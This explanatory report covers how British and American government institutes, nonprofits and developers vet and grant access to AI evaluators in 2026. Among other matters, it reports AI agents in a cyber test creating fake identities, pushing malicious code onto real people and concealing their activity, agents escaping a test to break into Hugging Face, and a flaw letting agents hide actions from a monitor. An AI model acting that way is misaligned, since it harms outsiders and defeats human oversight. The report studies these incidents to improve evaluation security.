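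The arrangement also depends on good relations between Anthropic and the government. In February 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of Claude. It is unclear whether the nuclear tests continued. If Anthropic lost access to a government biology team, it could hire other virologists, but a retired nuclear weapons designer would still have to keep classified information secret and couldn't tell the company which of Claude's answers were right.

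## Government testers in Britain and the United States

The government staff who tested Claude on nuclear weapons already had clearances when the work began. Two civilian organizations do most of the other government testing in Britain and the United States: UK AISI, in the British science and technology department, and CAISI, in the US Commerce Department. Both study whether AI models could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats, and both get access to models before their public release. UK AISI recruits technical staff from almost any country and publishes many of its results. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 on instructions from Trump administration officials.

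### Who can work at UK AISI

British government jobs come with one of four main levels of checks. Each level generally adds to the one below it.

| Check | What it covers | Where UK AISI uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Identity, right to work, recent jobs, and convictions that are recent or serious | A condition of joining the cyber team |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | A security questionnaire, older convictions, and the records of MI5, the domestic security service | The cyber team strongly prefers people who are eligible |
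| Security Check | Credit and financial history, sometimes with a full review of the person's finances and checks on relatives | A condition of one job managing programmes |
| Developed Vetting | Detailed questionnaires, financial checks, and interviews with the applicant and people who know them | A possible demand in at least one other job |

According to UK AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the level of vetting depends on the job, and some jobs need no national security vetting. The examples in the table come from individual notices. *Expression of Interest*, for people who want to join the Cyber & Autonomous Systems team, requires only the baseline check for most posts. An AISI notice for a programme manager requires the Security Check. A programme manager may therefore need a stricter check than someone who tests whether a model can break into computers.

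The cyber notice could be out of date, since it refers to a government department by its name from before July 2024. But the difference also fits the purpose of British clearances. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says the Security Check is for people with frequent, unsupervised access to information classified as Secret, or supervised access to Top Secret. A programme manager who works with the intelligence agencies might see such information every week, while a cyber researcher might work with a model whose safeguards are off without seeing anything classified.

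The Security Check can also apply to people whose jobs would give them a good understanding of secrets but no direct access to them. That might include a biologist at UK AISI who reads only unclassified test questions but can infer from them which weapons worry the intelligence agencies. Developed Vetting is much more intrusive. The Ministry of Defence Police require it for officers who guard the Atomic Weapons Establishment, where Britain makes its nuclear warheads, and a vetting officer interviews each of them in detail.

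The two higher levels of clearance are difficult for recent immigrants to get. UK AISI's careers page gives the usual minimum as two or more years of recent residence in Britain for the Counter-Terrorist Check and the Security Check, and ten or more for Developed Vetting. The programme manager's notice gives five years for the Security Check. A third AISI notice gives two years for the Security Check and about five for Developed Vetting. All of these are guidelines, qualified by words like "usually" or "normally", so security staff probably have some discretion. A chemist who moved to London in October 2024 could qualify for the Security Check now under the two-year minimum, but would have to wait until October 2029 under the five-year minimum.

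Nationality matters less, at least for scientists and engineers. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, including testing models, and sponsors their visas, presumably because the skills it needs are rare. Candidates for non-technical jobs must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for example by being a Commonwealth citizen or having permission to stay in Britain indefinitely.

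Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the institute's red team, which tries to get past models' safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of the institute's experts persuading a chatbot to give a recipe for anthrax. It reports that the institute's roughly 100 employees come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

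If the post allowed it, the Dutch virologist could start a technical job at UK AISI after the baseline check and become eligible for the Security Check some years later. Until then, the institute could use its named access lists to keep her away from classified work. In the United States, she would first have to become a citizen.

Under the British approach, a foreign intelligence service could send a well-qualified researcher with a clean record, and the baseline check would be unlikely to expose her. Even the Counter-Terrorist Check relies partly on MI5 records, which may contain little about someone who has just arrived in the country. UK AISI also offers hybrid working and occasional remote work abroad, so at least some of its work happens outside secure premises. The institute accepts some risk of espionage so that it can hire people it otherwise couldn't. This seems reasonable for unclassified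 work as long as the institute limits what each newcomer can access.

### The cyber test of July 2026

On the morning of July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains what happened.

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. It ran seven AI models on them, 122 times in total. The models worked as agents, planning and carrying out many steps without a person directing each one. To find out the most the models could do, staff had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

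UK AISI counted 19 actions that agents took on the real internet outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs aren't independent cases, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

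That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

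The agents did not break out of a sealed environment, because staff had left the route to the internet open. UK AISI gave several other reasons for what went wrong:

- Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test while it ran. General security monitoring caught the Tor traffic on July 28, but the unwanted activity had begun on July 25.
- Mistakes in some prompts made the task look impossible within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the correct instructions.
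- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. Staff had not thought such an instruction necessary for models with safety training.
- The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Staff vetting does not address any of these failures. UK AISI doesn't suggest that any employee meant harm, and a review of the testers' debts and relatives would not have found a mistake in a prompt. Someone who had passed Developed Vetting could have made the same decision about internet access. Having a colleague check the prompts before the test would have been more useful than a stricter background check.

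The incident is indirectly relevant to vetting, because a tester who wanted to cause harm could have chosen the same settings on purpose and helped the agents. UK AISI's report shows that unwanted activity could continue for up to three days before an alert. Vetting might keep such a tester out, but it would not stop a misbehaving agent. Live monitoring and limits on internet access would hinder both.

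### What UK AISI changed

UK AISI stopped all related tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It later paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and began auditing earlier tests for similar behavior. It also said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

On October 1, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute announced that it could resume most of its evaluations. It had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, and had made three main changes:

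- Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, and finer network controls limit what the agents can reach.
- New monitoring watches evaluations as they run. The institute had promised a system that could block an action as well as report it.
- Staff have revised how they design tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. The promised measures included checking beforehand that an agent can solve the task in the intended way.

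The institute called this a first phase. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, which suggests that it knew how to prevent much of the problem but had made an exception for cyber ranges. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement about such incidents that detecting them afterwards would not be enough.

In a follow-up on October 23, AISI (2026) treated Mythos 5's failure to respect limits as one cause of its behavior, but said that a test environment must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves. This standard is stricter than the one usually applied to staff, because employers normally place some trust in people they have vetted.

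US agencies gave similar advice after OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents of their own. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten voluntary practices that CAISSI published on October 16 with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. One is to give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires, which is close to the need-to-know rule for cleared people. Others cover shutting agents down, preserving evidence, and having senior leaders approve the risk before testing starts again.

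The Vanguard USA also reports that the last practice is to tell the public about incidents, where appropriate, as early as feasible. By then CAISI had not published its own assessments for months.

### CAISSI and its agreements with developers

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave it its current name in 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

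The center can't force a company to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it extended its agreements to Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Cybersecurity Dive called the new arrangement a significant reversal, because the Trump administration had earlier abolished security reviews it considered too burdensome. Officials changed their minds after Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was too good at finding software flaws to be released publicly.

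Under the agreements, the center receives models with reduced guardrails. The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, where testers can use government secrets or try attacks that the government wouldn't want to reveal to the developer.

Staff who see classified material in these tests need clearances, which rules out nearly all non-citizens. Unclassified testing doesn't legally require a clearance, although federal employees normally undergo some background investigation. A small organization that does both kinds of work has an incentive to hire only people who could get a clearance, because it can then move staff freely between projects. UK AISI can more easily bring in a foreign specialist first and clear them later.

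Links to a developer may also count against someone. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began leading the center. Some officials thought this came from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. If they were right, he lost the job because of his former employer, even though no clearance guideline treats working for an American AI company as a problem. A tester judging his old colleagues' work could be a legitimate concern, but a conflict-of-interest rule that applied to former employees of every developer would deal with it more fairly.

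### How the results left public view

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had canceled an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

About a week later, the Hindustan Times story reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing assessments while they put the order into effect. Officials also made it remove its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The center kept testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A national security memo from the same period mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the center.

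The White House finalized its framework for testing new models by the beginning of August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the public doesn't know what standards companies have to meet. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell whether he meant that the testers found nothing alarming, found something that OpenAI fixed, or worked quickly.

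The restrictions then reached British testers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving UK AISI access, and told the institute that no organization outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep later models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

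The policy applied to UK AISI's testers regardless of how well Britain had vetted them. An employee with Developed Vetting and twenty years in intelligence would have had to wait just like a new recruit. Better British vetting would have made no difference if the White House simply wanted to see the models first. If it was worried about leaks, it could have asked for particular testers or conditions instead of excluding the whole institute.

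In October the United States reversed the policy. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he confirmed UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan also admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on such an arrangement to last.

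AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, reports that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The director who followed the former Anthropic researcher had resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute was filling in as director.

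### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The White House has explained little of this in public. It didn't respond to CBS News, and it gave AP a general statement about continued American leadership. The best argument for secrecy comes from a Semafor columnist, who suggested that early testing lets the government learn what new models can do before others find out. That knowledge would help with cyber defense and with attacks on other countries' systems, and it would be less useful if everyone had it. An official might add, as with the nuclear tests, that publishing a strong result would show attackers which model to try.

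The same columnist criticized the process, arguing that regulators don't approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. AP makes a similar comparison with federal crash tests, whose results the government shares with the public. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, while crash test results don't help anyone cause crashes. It is a better argument for publishing the standards, since car companies and their customers know what the crash test involves.

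AP reports that some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected, according to AP, that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked what government testing was for if companies were also supposed to hire their own evaluators under Trump's voluntary safety accord.

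Others told AP that working closely with the White House could bring the center more attention and more money, which it needs. Reporting to the White House isn't improper in itself, since the president is responsible for national security. But outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had changed a finding for security reasons or to avoid embarrassing a company. Clearances don't help with this, because the officials who decide what to release may all hold them.

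### Keeping people, methods and findings secret

Officials could publish what a test found without saying who performed it, or say who performed it and withhold the findings, but they tend to defend both kinds of secrecy together.

Some testers' names should be concealed because a criminal or a foreign government might try to bribe or hack someone who has a model with its safeguards off. But concealing names also prevents outsiders from checking whether testers used to work for the developer. UK AISI lets senior staff such as Davies speak publicly, and it could still keep a junior virologist's name private. Hiding her identity from the models may be harder. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in a sealed test environment, had worked out which organization was testing it and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

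Exact test questions, scoring guides and the wording that gets past a safeguard need protection because someone could reuse them. A general standard needs much less protection, such as a requirement that a model fail to complete an attack without help before its developer can release it. Hiding the standard also makes any later announcement harder to interpret. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, gave AP the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may conclude that the agent succeeded and miss a serious mistake along the way. A government statement that a model had "passed" would also mean little without some account of what the testers had checked.

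How Britain and the United States handled Astra shows that officials can publish findings without revealing everything. OpenAI submitted the model to the US government, which released nothing. UK AISI also tested it before release, and on September 28 reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. UK AISI had also published its results on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, six days after Anthropic announced that model. The White House restored British access a week or more later, which it probably would not have done if it thought such reports seriously endangered the United States, unless Britain accepted conditions that neither government has disclosed.

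The American halt wasn't complete, either. In late July, UK AISI published on its website a joint assessment in which the two institutes found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind leading American models at cyber tasks. The result was probably easy to release because it didn't embarrass an American developer.

DualChem, a set of chemistry questions that Scale AI produced with CAISSI, came out in October 2026. Scale published part of the work and withheld the rest. The two organizations had agreed in February 2025 to do joint research, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts collected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. FedScoop names Madhu Sehwag as Scale's research lead and gives the reviewers' qualifications, but doesn't mention clearances.

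Scale tested about 30 models and released overall results. On average, the models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Sehwag's team also found that the models and the experts often differed considerably on how dangerous a question was. The researchers had expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit more often, but found no such pattern. A developer could use that finding to improve its safeguards, and a reader learns almost nothing from it about how to make a chemical weapon.

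The questions remain private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. They have to trust a company that sells testing services to governments and told FedScoop it could build similar tests in any subject officials cared about. CAISSI's involvement gives some reassurance, but the center has not published its own assessment of the models. The center could let a few outside chemists inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. The chemists wouldn't need security clearances, because the questions concern ambiguous uses of chemistry rather than state secrets.

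DualChem was also easier to discuss openly because its designers had avoided explicitly harmful requests. A test that compares a model's answers with a secret weapons program couldn't fully follow the same approach. When FedScoop asked Scale about its other work with CAISSI, the company said it couldn't share details.

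## Independent evaluators and the developers' own vetting

Unlike government institutes, independent evaluators and the AI developers that give them access usually can't ask the state to vet their staff. Yet some of these small evaluators test unreleased models with safeguards partly turned off, so they and the developers have had to find their own ways of deciding whom to trust.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5

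SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. For that week, OpenAI switched off the filter that blocks dangerous biology requests, but both versions could still refuse requests. SecureBio therefore had more freedom than an ordinary customer but less than it would have had with a helpful-only model.

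The newer of the two versions took four written tests:

| Test | Subject | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, without overtly hazardous material | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse | 64.7% | 0.1% |
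| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The model beat every human expert on the first three tests. On the fourth, the only expert who did better had answered just two questions. Many experts answered only the questions in their own field, so these comparisons are less precise than they seem.

The near absence of refusals on the pathogen test is more relevant to vetting. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, refused 35 percent of the same test. Part of the difference may be due to the missing filter, since SecureBio's refusal figures for GPT-5.4 on another test included blocks by the model's filters. If so, SecureBio's staff got answers about dangerous viruses that the public version would withhold.

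SecureBio also gave the model practical tasks on a computer. One was to design DNA fragments that would evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The model fully or partly refused this task 23 percent of the time, but even then it usually gave a partly correct answer. In a set of nine protein design tasks, it sometimes wrote that it couldn't recommend a tool for a risky purpose and then named several suitable ones. Counting refusals without reading the replies would have made the model look safer than it was.

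Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience then spent about 22 hours talking to the two versions. The model generally gave broad principles without practical details, although an innocent-sounding explanation sometimes weakened its refusals. When one expert described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed much the same experiments as a real study that was still unpublished. It also correctly interpreted two figures from that study. Evaluators may therefore share valuable secrets of their own during a test, and a developer that logs the conversation could read them.

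SecureBio concluded that the model's caution probably made it less useful to beginners, but it might still help experienced people choose a direction and spot the difficult steps. SecureBio didn't systematically try to break the safeguards, so it couldn't say how well they would hold up against someone determined to get past them.

A week is a short time for this work. SecureBio follows a voluntary standard from an association of evaluators, AEF-1, which advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra, a later model, but gave it four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a test. A contractor's Secret clearance takes more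 than six months on average, so any check that starts when the developer gives notice would have to be far quicker.

### What SecureBio says about security

SecureBio published its scores and general findings without the developer's approval of its conclusions. Where it quoted the model's advice on protein design, it replaced the dangerous purpose and the names of the tools with bracketed descriptions. Readers can see that the model contradicted itself without learning what it recommended.

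In a separate statement of its practices, SecureBio says it keeps a list of prompts that it thinks models should refuse, and withholds material that would fall under that list. It may also consult academics, civil society groups and governments about what to withhold. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it makes them look bad. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

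Several of SecureBio's practices protect its tests from the developers. It keeps some questions private and runs them regularly to see whether a model does suspiciously better on the questions that others have seen. It puts unique strings of text in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. When it runs a private test for a company, it doesn't share the answers or scoring guides. It can also decline a job if the protections against harmful use are inadequate.

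The statement doesn't mention background checks or any other screening of SecureBio's staff. SecureBio may well screen them, and scientists who have worked in high-containment laboratories may have passed government checks in earlier jobs. SecureBio discloses its funding and conflicts of interest, so outsiders can judge whether it has a reason to flatter OpenAI, but it doesn't tell the public how it would notice an employee who planned to misuse a transcript.

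Developers don't seem to have agreed on a standard either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, wants outside assessors to show "security readiness" before they get privileged access. This means having strict data-handling rules, confidentiality agreements and access controls. The Forum asks for stronger security guarantees when a developer provides a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. It doesn't specify a clearance or a background check. It also notes that few people combine expertise in testing models with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. A developer that turned away one such person over a minor problem might struggle to find another.

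### Bug bounties and trusted access

A developer sometimes wants help from people it doesn't know. OpenAI, for example, has run bug bounties that pay people to get past a model's biology safeguards. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, OpenAI chooses whom to invite, and participants sign a confidentiality agreement.

An affiliation check is weak protection against a determined attacker, because a university can confirm that someone works there but not what they intend. This is acceptable in a bounty because participants attack a model whose safeguards are on. If one of them succeeds, a stranger with an ordinary account could probably have done the same. The confidentiality agreement matters more, because anyone who learned the winning prompt could use it to get dangerous answers until OpenAI fixes the weakness. The agreement wouldn't stop a participant from using the prompt privately.

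OpenAI and Anthropic also run trusted-access programs, which use identity checks to decide who may use a model more freely for cyber or biology work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes OpenAI's cyber program, which began in February 2026. The program vets cybersecurity researchers and gives those it accepts more permissive models for defensive work. The paper notes that the program doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation.

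An identity check stops a banned user from returning under an invented name and lets the company know whom to report if the logs show an attack. It needn't exclude foreigners. The Dutch virologist from the earlier examples couldn't get an American clearance, but she could prove who she is from an office in Rotterdam. The company can't learn her intentions from a passport, though, so it has to watch what she does afterwards.

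Customers are easier for a developer to monitor than evaluators are. The developer can read its customers' logs, but an evaluator may have good reasons to withhold test questions and transcripts. If the developer agrees not to read this material, it gives up one of the main safeguards that make a light identity check acceptable. Someone else then has to monitor the evaluator, most obviously the evaluator's own organization.

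Approved researchers can still leak a model. In February 2023, Meta gave selected outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors along with inadequate protection. The leak was accidental on Meta's part, but whoever uploaded the files presumably did so deliberately. Because Meta gave the researchers files they could copy, one failure among many recipients was enough to release the model. Letting them use it only through Meta's servers would have protected it better than a stricter check on each researcher.

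### Beginners in uplift trials

Uplift trials need many participants, and most of them are useful because they have no relevant experience. A clearance would be slow and expensive for someone who spends a few weeks in a trial. Requiring clearances would probably also distort the results, since people willing to have investigators examine their finances and relationships may not resemble the general public.

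In a 2026 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave AI models to a randomly chosen group of the 153 novices they recruited, while the others had only the internet. The tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic material, with safer substitutes for the dangerous parts. About 5 percent of the people with AI and 7 percent of those without it completed the main series of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

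Because the tasks were safer, the organizers had less reason to check whether each participant was trustworthy. Someone with bad intentions would have gained some practice in ordinary laboratory techniques, which university courses also teach. However, substitutes leave some doubt about how much a model would help with dangerous work. A model might help with a harmless virus but refuse to help with a dangerous one, or the dangerous one might involve difficulties that the substitute lacks.

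Safe substitutes are harder to arrange when participants write attack plans, as they did in Amazon's trial. Organizers can still invent the target and the attacker, withhold the expert graders' comments from participants, and reserve the most sensitive questions for a few specialists. Only a handful of people would then need vetting, instead of several hundred.

### The RUSI framework

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. It draws on 39 experts, including people from AI developers, evaluation groups and cybersecurity, most of whom met in three online workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project, though the authors say the views are not Google's. The paper covers only closed models, which users can't download, and only private evaluators, not government testers.

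They identify seven risks from giving outsiders access, and an eighth category, weaponization, for the harm that can result. Their proposed controls include several checks on people:

| Risk | What happens | Checks on people or organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model | Security screening of personnel |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one | Approval based on need to know |
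| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden flaw | No separate entry |
| Jailbreak | Someone gets past the safeguards | None; a limited period of access instead |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Security training |
| Credential compromise | An attacker uses an evaluator's login | Security training; a review of the evaluator's security before access |
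| Access persistence | An account stays open after the work ends | Regular checks of who still has access |
| Weaponization | Someone uses the model to cause real harm | Third-party vetting; access that depends on clearance or the scope of the evaluation |

Most of these checks concern carelessness and stolen passwords. The authors propose vetting people for trustworthiness only to protect the developer's model from theft and the public from weapons. They make the developer responsible for tiered access, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for screening and vetting.

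The table doesn't define "clearance", which could mean a government's decision or a company's own list of trusted people. The difference matters a great deal for a foreign scientist. The phrase "clearance or scope" also allows a developer to avoid clearances entirely by tailoring access to the task. Both those who want mandatory clearances for evaluators and those who want none could therefore cite the table.

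The authors also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably but isn't the main route, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. Some of the ratings are:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Jailbreak | Weaponization | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
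| Asking the model questions | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's internal workings | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internal workings | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

The ability to change a model gets the worst ratings overall, because someone could remove its safety training or plant a flaw that affects later users. Asking the model questions and reading evaluation results are rated the safest kinds of access.

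That order makes sense for a developer protecting its technology, but less so for a weapons test. An evaluation's results could include a transcript in which a specialist has marked which instructions for making a pathogen would work, and that would surely make more than a low contribution to weaponization. The experts seem to have had a different case in mind, since their example for that rating is an attacker who learns what to target from a developer's threat models. The authors call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them, and a separate row for weapons transcripts would be a sensible addition.

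They also admit that some of the threats are hypothetical, and their real examples mostly involve hackers, criminals and a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, rather than evaluators. The shortage of cases involving evaluators could mean that they have behaved well, or that few have had access worth abusing. Companies also disclose few incidents. Without better data, nobody can calculate how many thefts or attacks a screening requirement would prevent.

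### How access levels treat dangerous answers

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which Hurel and colleagues also use. At the first level, evaluators can only ask the model questions and read its answers. At the second, they can also see some of its internal workings and train it further on examples they choose. At the third, they can see and alter almost everything. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought companies could already offer the second level without significant security risks. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried the third level on a closed model.

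The first level includes helpful-only models and permission to switch off the filters. So a biologist who questions an unrestricted model about pathogens has the lowest level of access, while a mathematician who studies the internal workings of a chatbot with all its safeguards on could have the highest. A company that vetted people according to these levels would investigate the mathematician more thoroughly, which would help protect its trade secrets but do little to prevent a biological attack.

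The same pattern appears in their list of safeguards, which includes personnel screening, alongside escorts and supervised reading rooms, for evaluators who need to visit the company. That measure wouldn't cover an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model from home, though the company could still limit her account and log her activity. For the most hazardous reports, such as a company's own biology test transcripts, they suggest giving access only to evaluators with strong security. That is closer to what a weapons evaluation needs, because the restriction depends on how dangerous the material is.

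*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) classifies threats by how much skill an attacker needs and how far the threat depends on someone wanting to cause harm. It places a resentful contractor at one extreme, with very little skill and a strong motive. An evaluator who leaves a password in an unprotected file needs hardly any motive. A background check might catch the contractor if the resentment had already caused trouble elsewhere, but the careless evaluator would pass.

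For careless evaluators, they recommend the kind of training that auditors receive, including past examples of mishandled information, practice breaches and clear instructions about whom to tell. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, where the company can fully control access, but expect governments to resist inspections by foreigners for fear of espionage. They also suggest that national AI institutes could accredit evaluators, so that a small nonprofit could go through one assessment instead of a separate one for each developer.

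### Bringing evaluators inside

OpenAI tried on-site evaluation from July 21 to August 11, 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who used OpenAI devices and couldn't take them off the premises.

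Despite these restrictions, the researchers found serious problems, including a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. They published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators weren't free to reveal what it had redacted.

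OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate a more serious incident, in which its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three researchers spent six days on site over three visits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Personnel screening doesn't cover AI agents, so an evaluation team that used them to read weapons transcripts would also have to control where the agents ran and what they could send out.

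In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same, speaking of "employee-like access". Anthropic then announced that it would bring in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behavior. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work itself. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

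NPR points out that Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses. Even if a security investigator found nothing wrong with any of the Faculty staff, their employer would still have a financial reason to keep Anthropic happy. METR has disclosed a milder version of this problem. It takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but says that the free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

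OpenAI took longer to agree on terms. On September 22 it published principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods presumably limit how soon someone can move between an assessor and a developer, which would address the companies' fear, reported by CNA, that evaluators will take secrets to a rival.

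ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. The firms are to assess whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None of the four is assigned to test models' knowledge of weapons. The arrangements still matter for weapons testing because developers may reuse the terms when they give biologists or cyber specialists internal access.

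### Who approves the evaluators

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which employees the team can speak to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property.

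Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It called the program a beginning and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

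Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credited OpenAI for starting a program nobody had forced on it and praised its choice of partners, but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. "Employee-like" needn't mean unlimited, since few employees can read everything in a large company, but ordinary employees don't usually need permission before a colleague can tell them about a problem.

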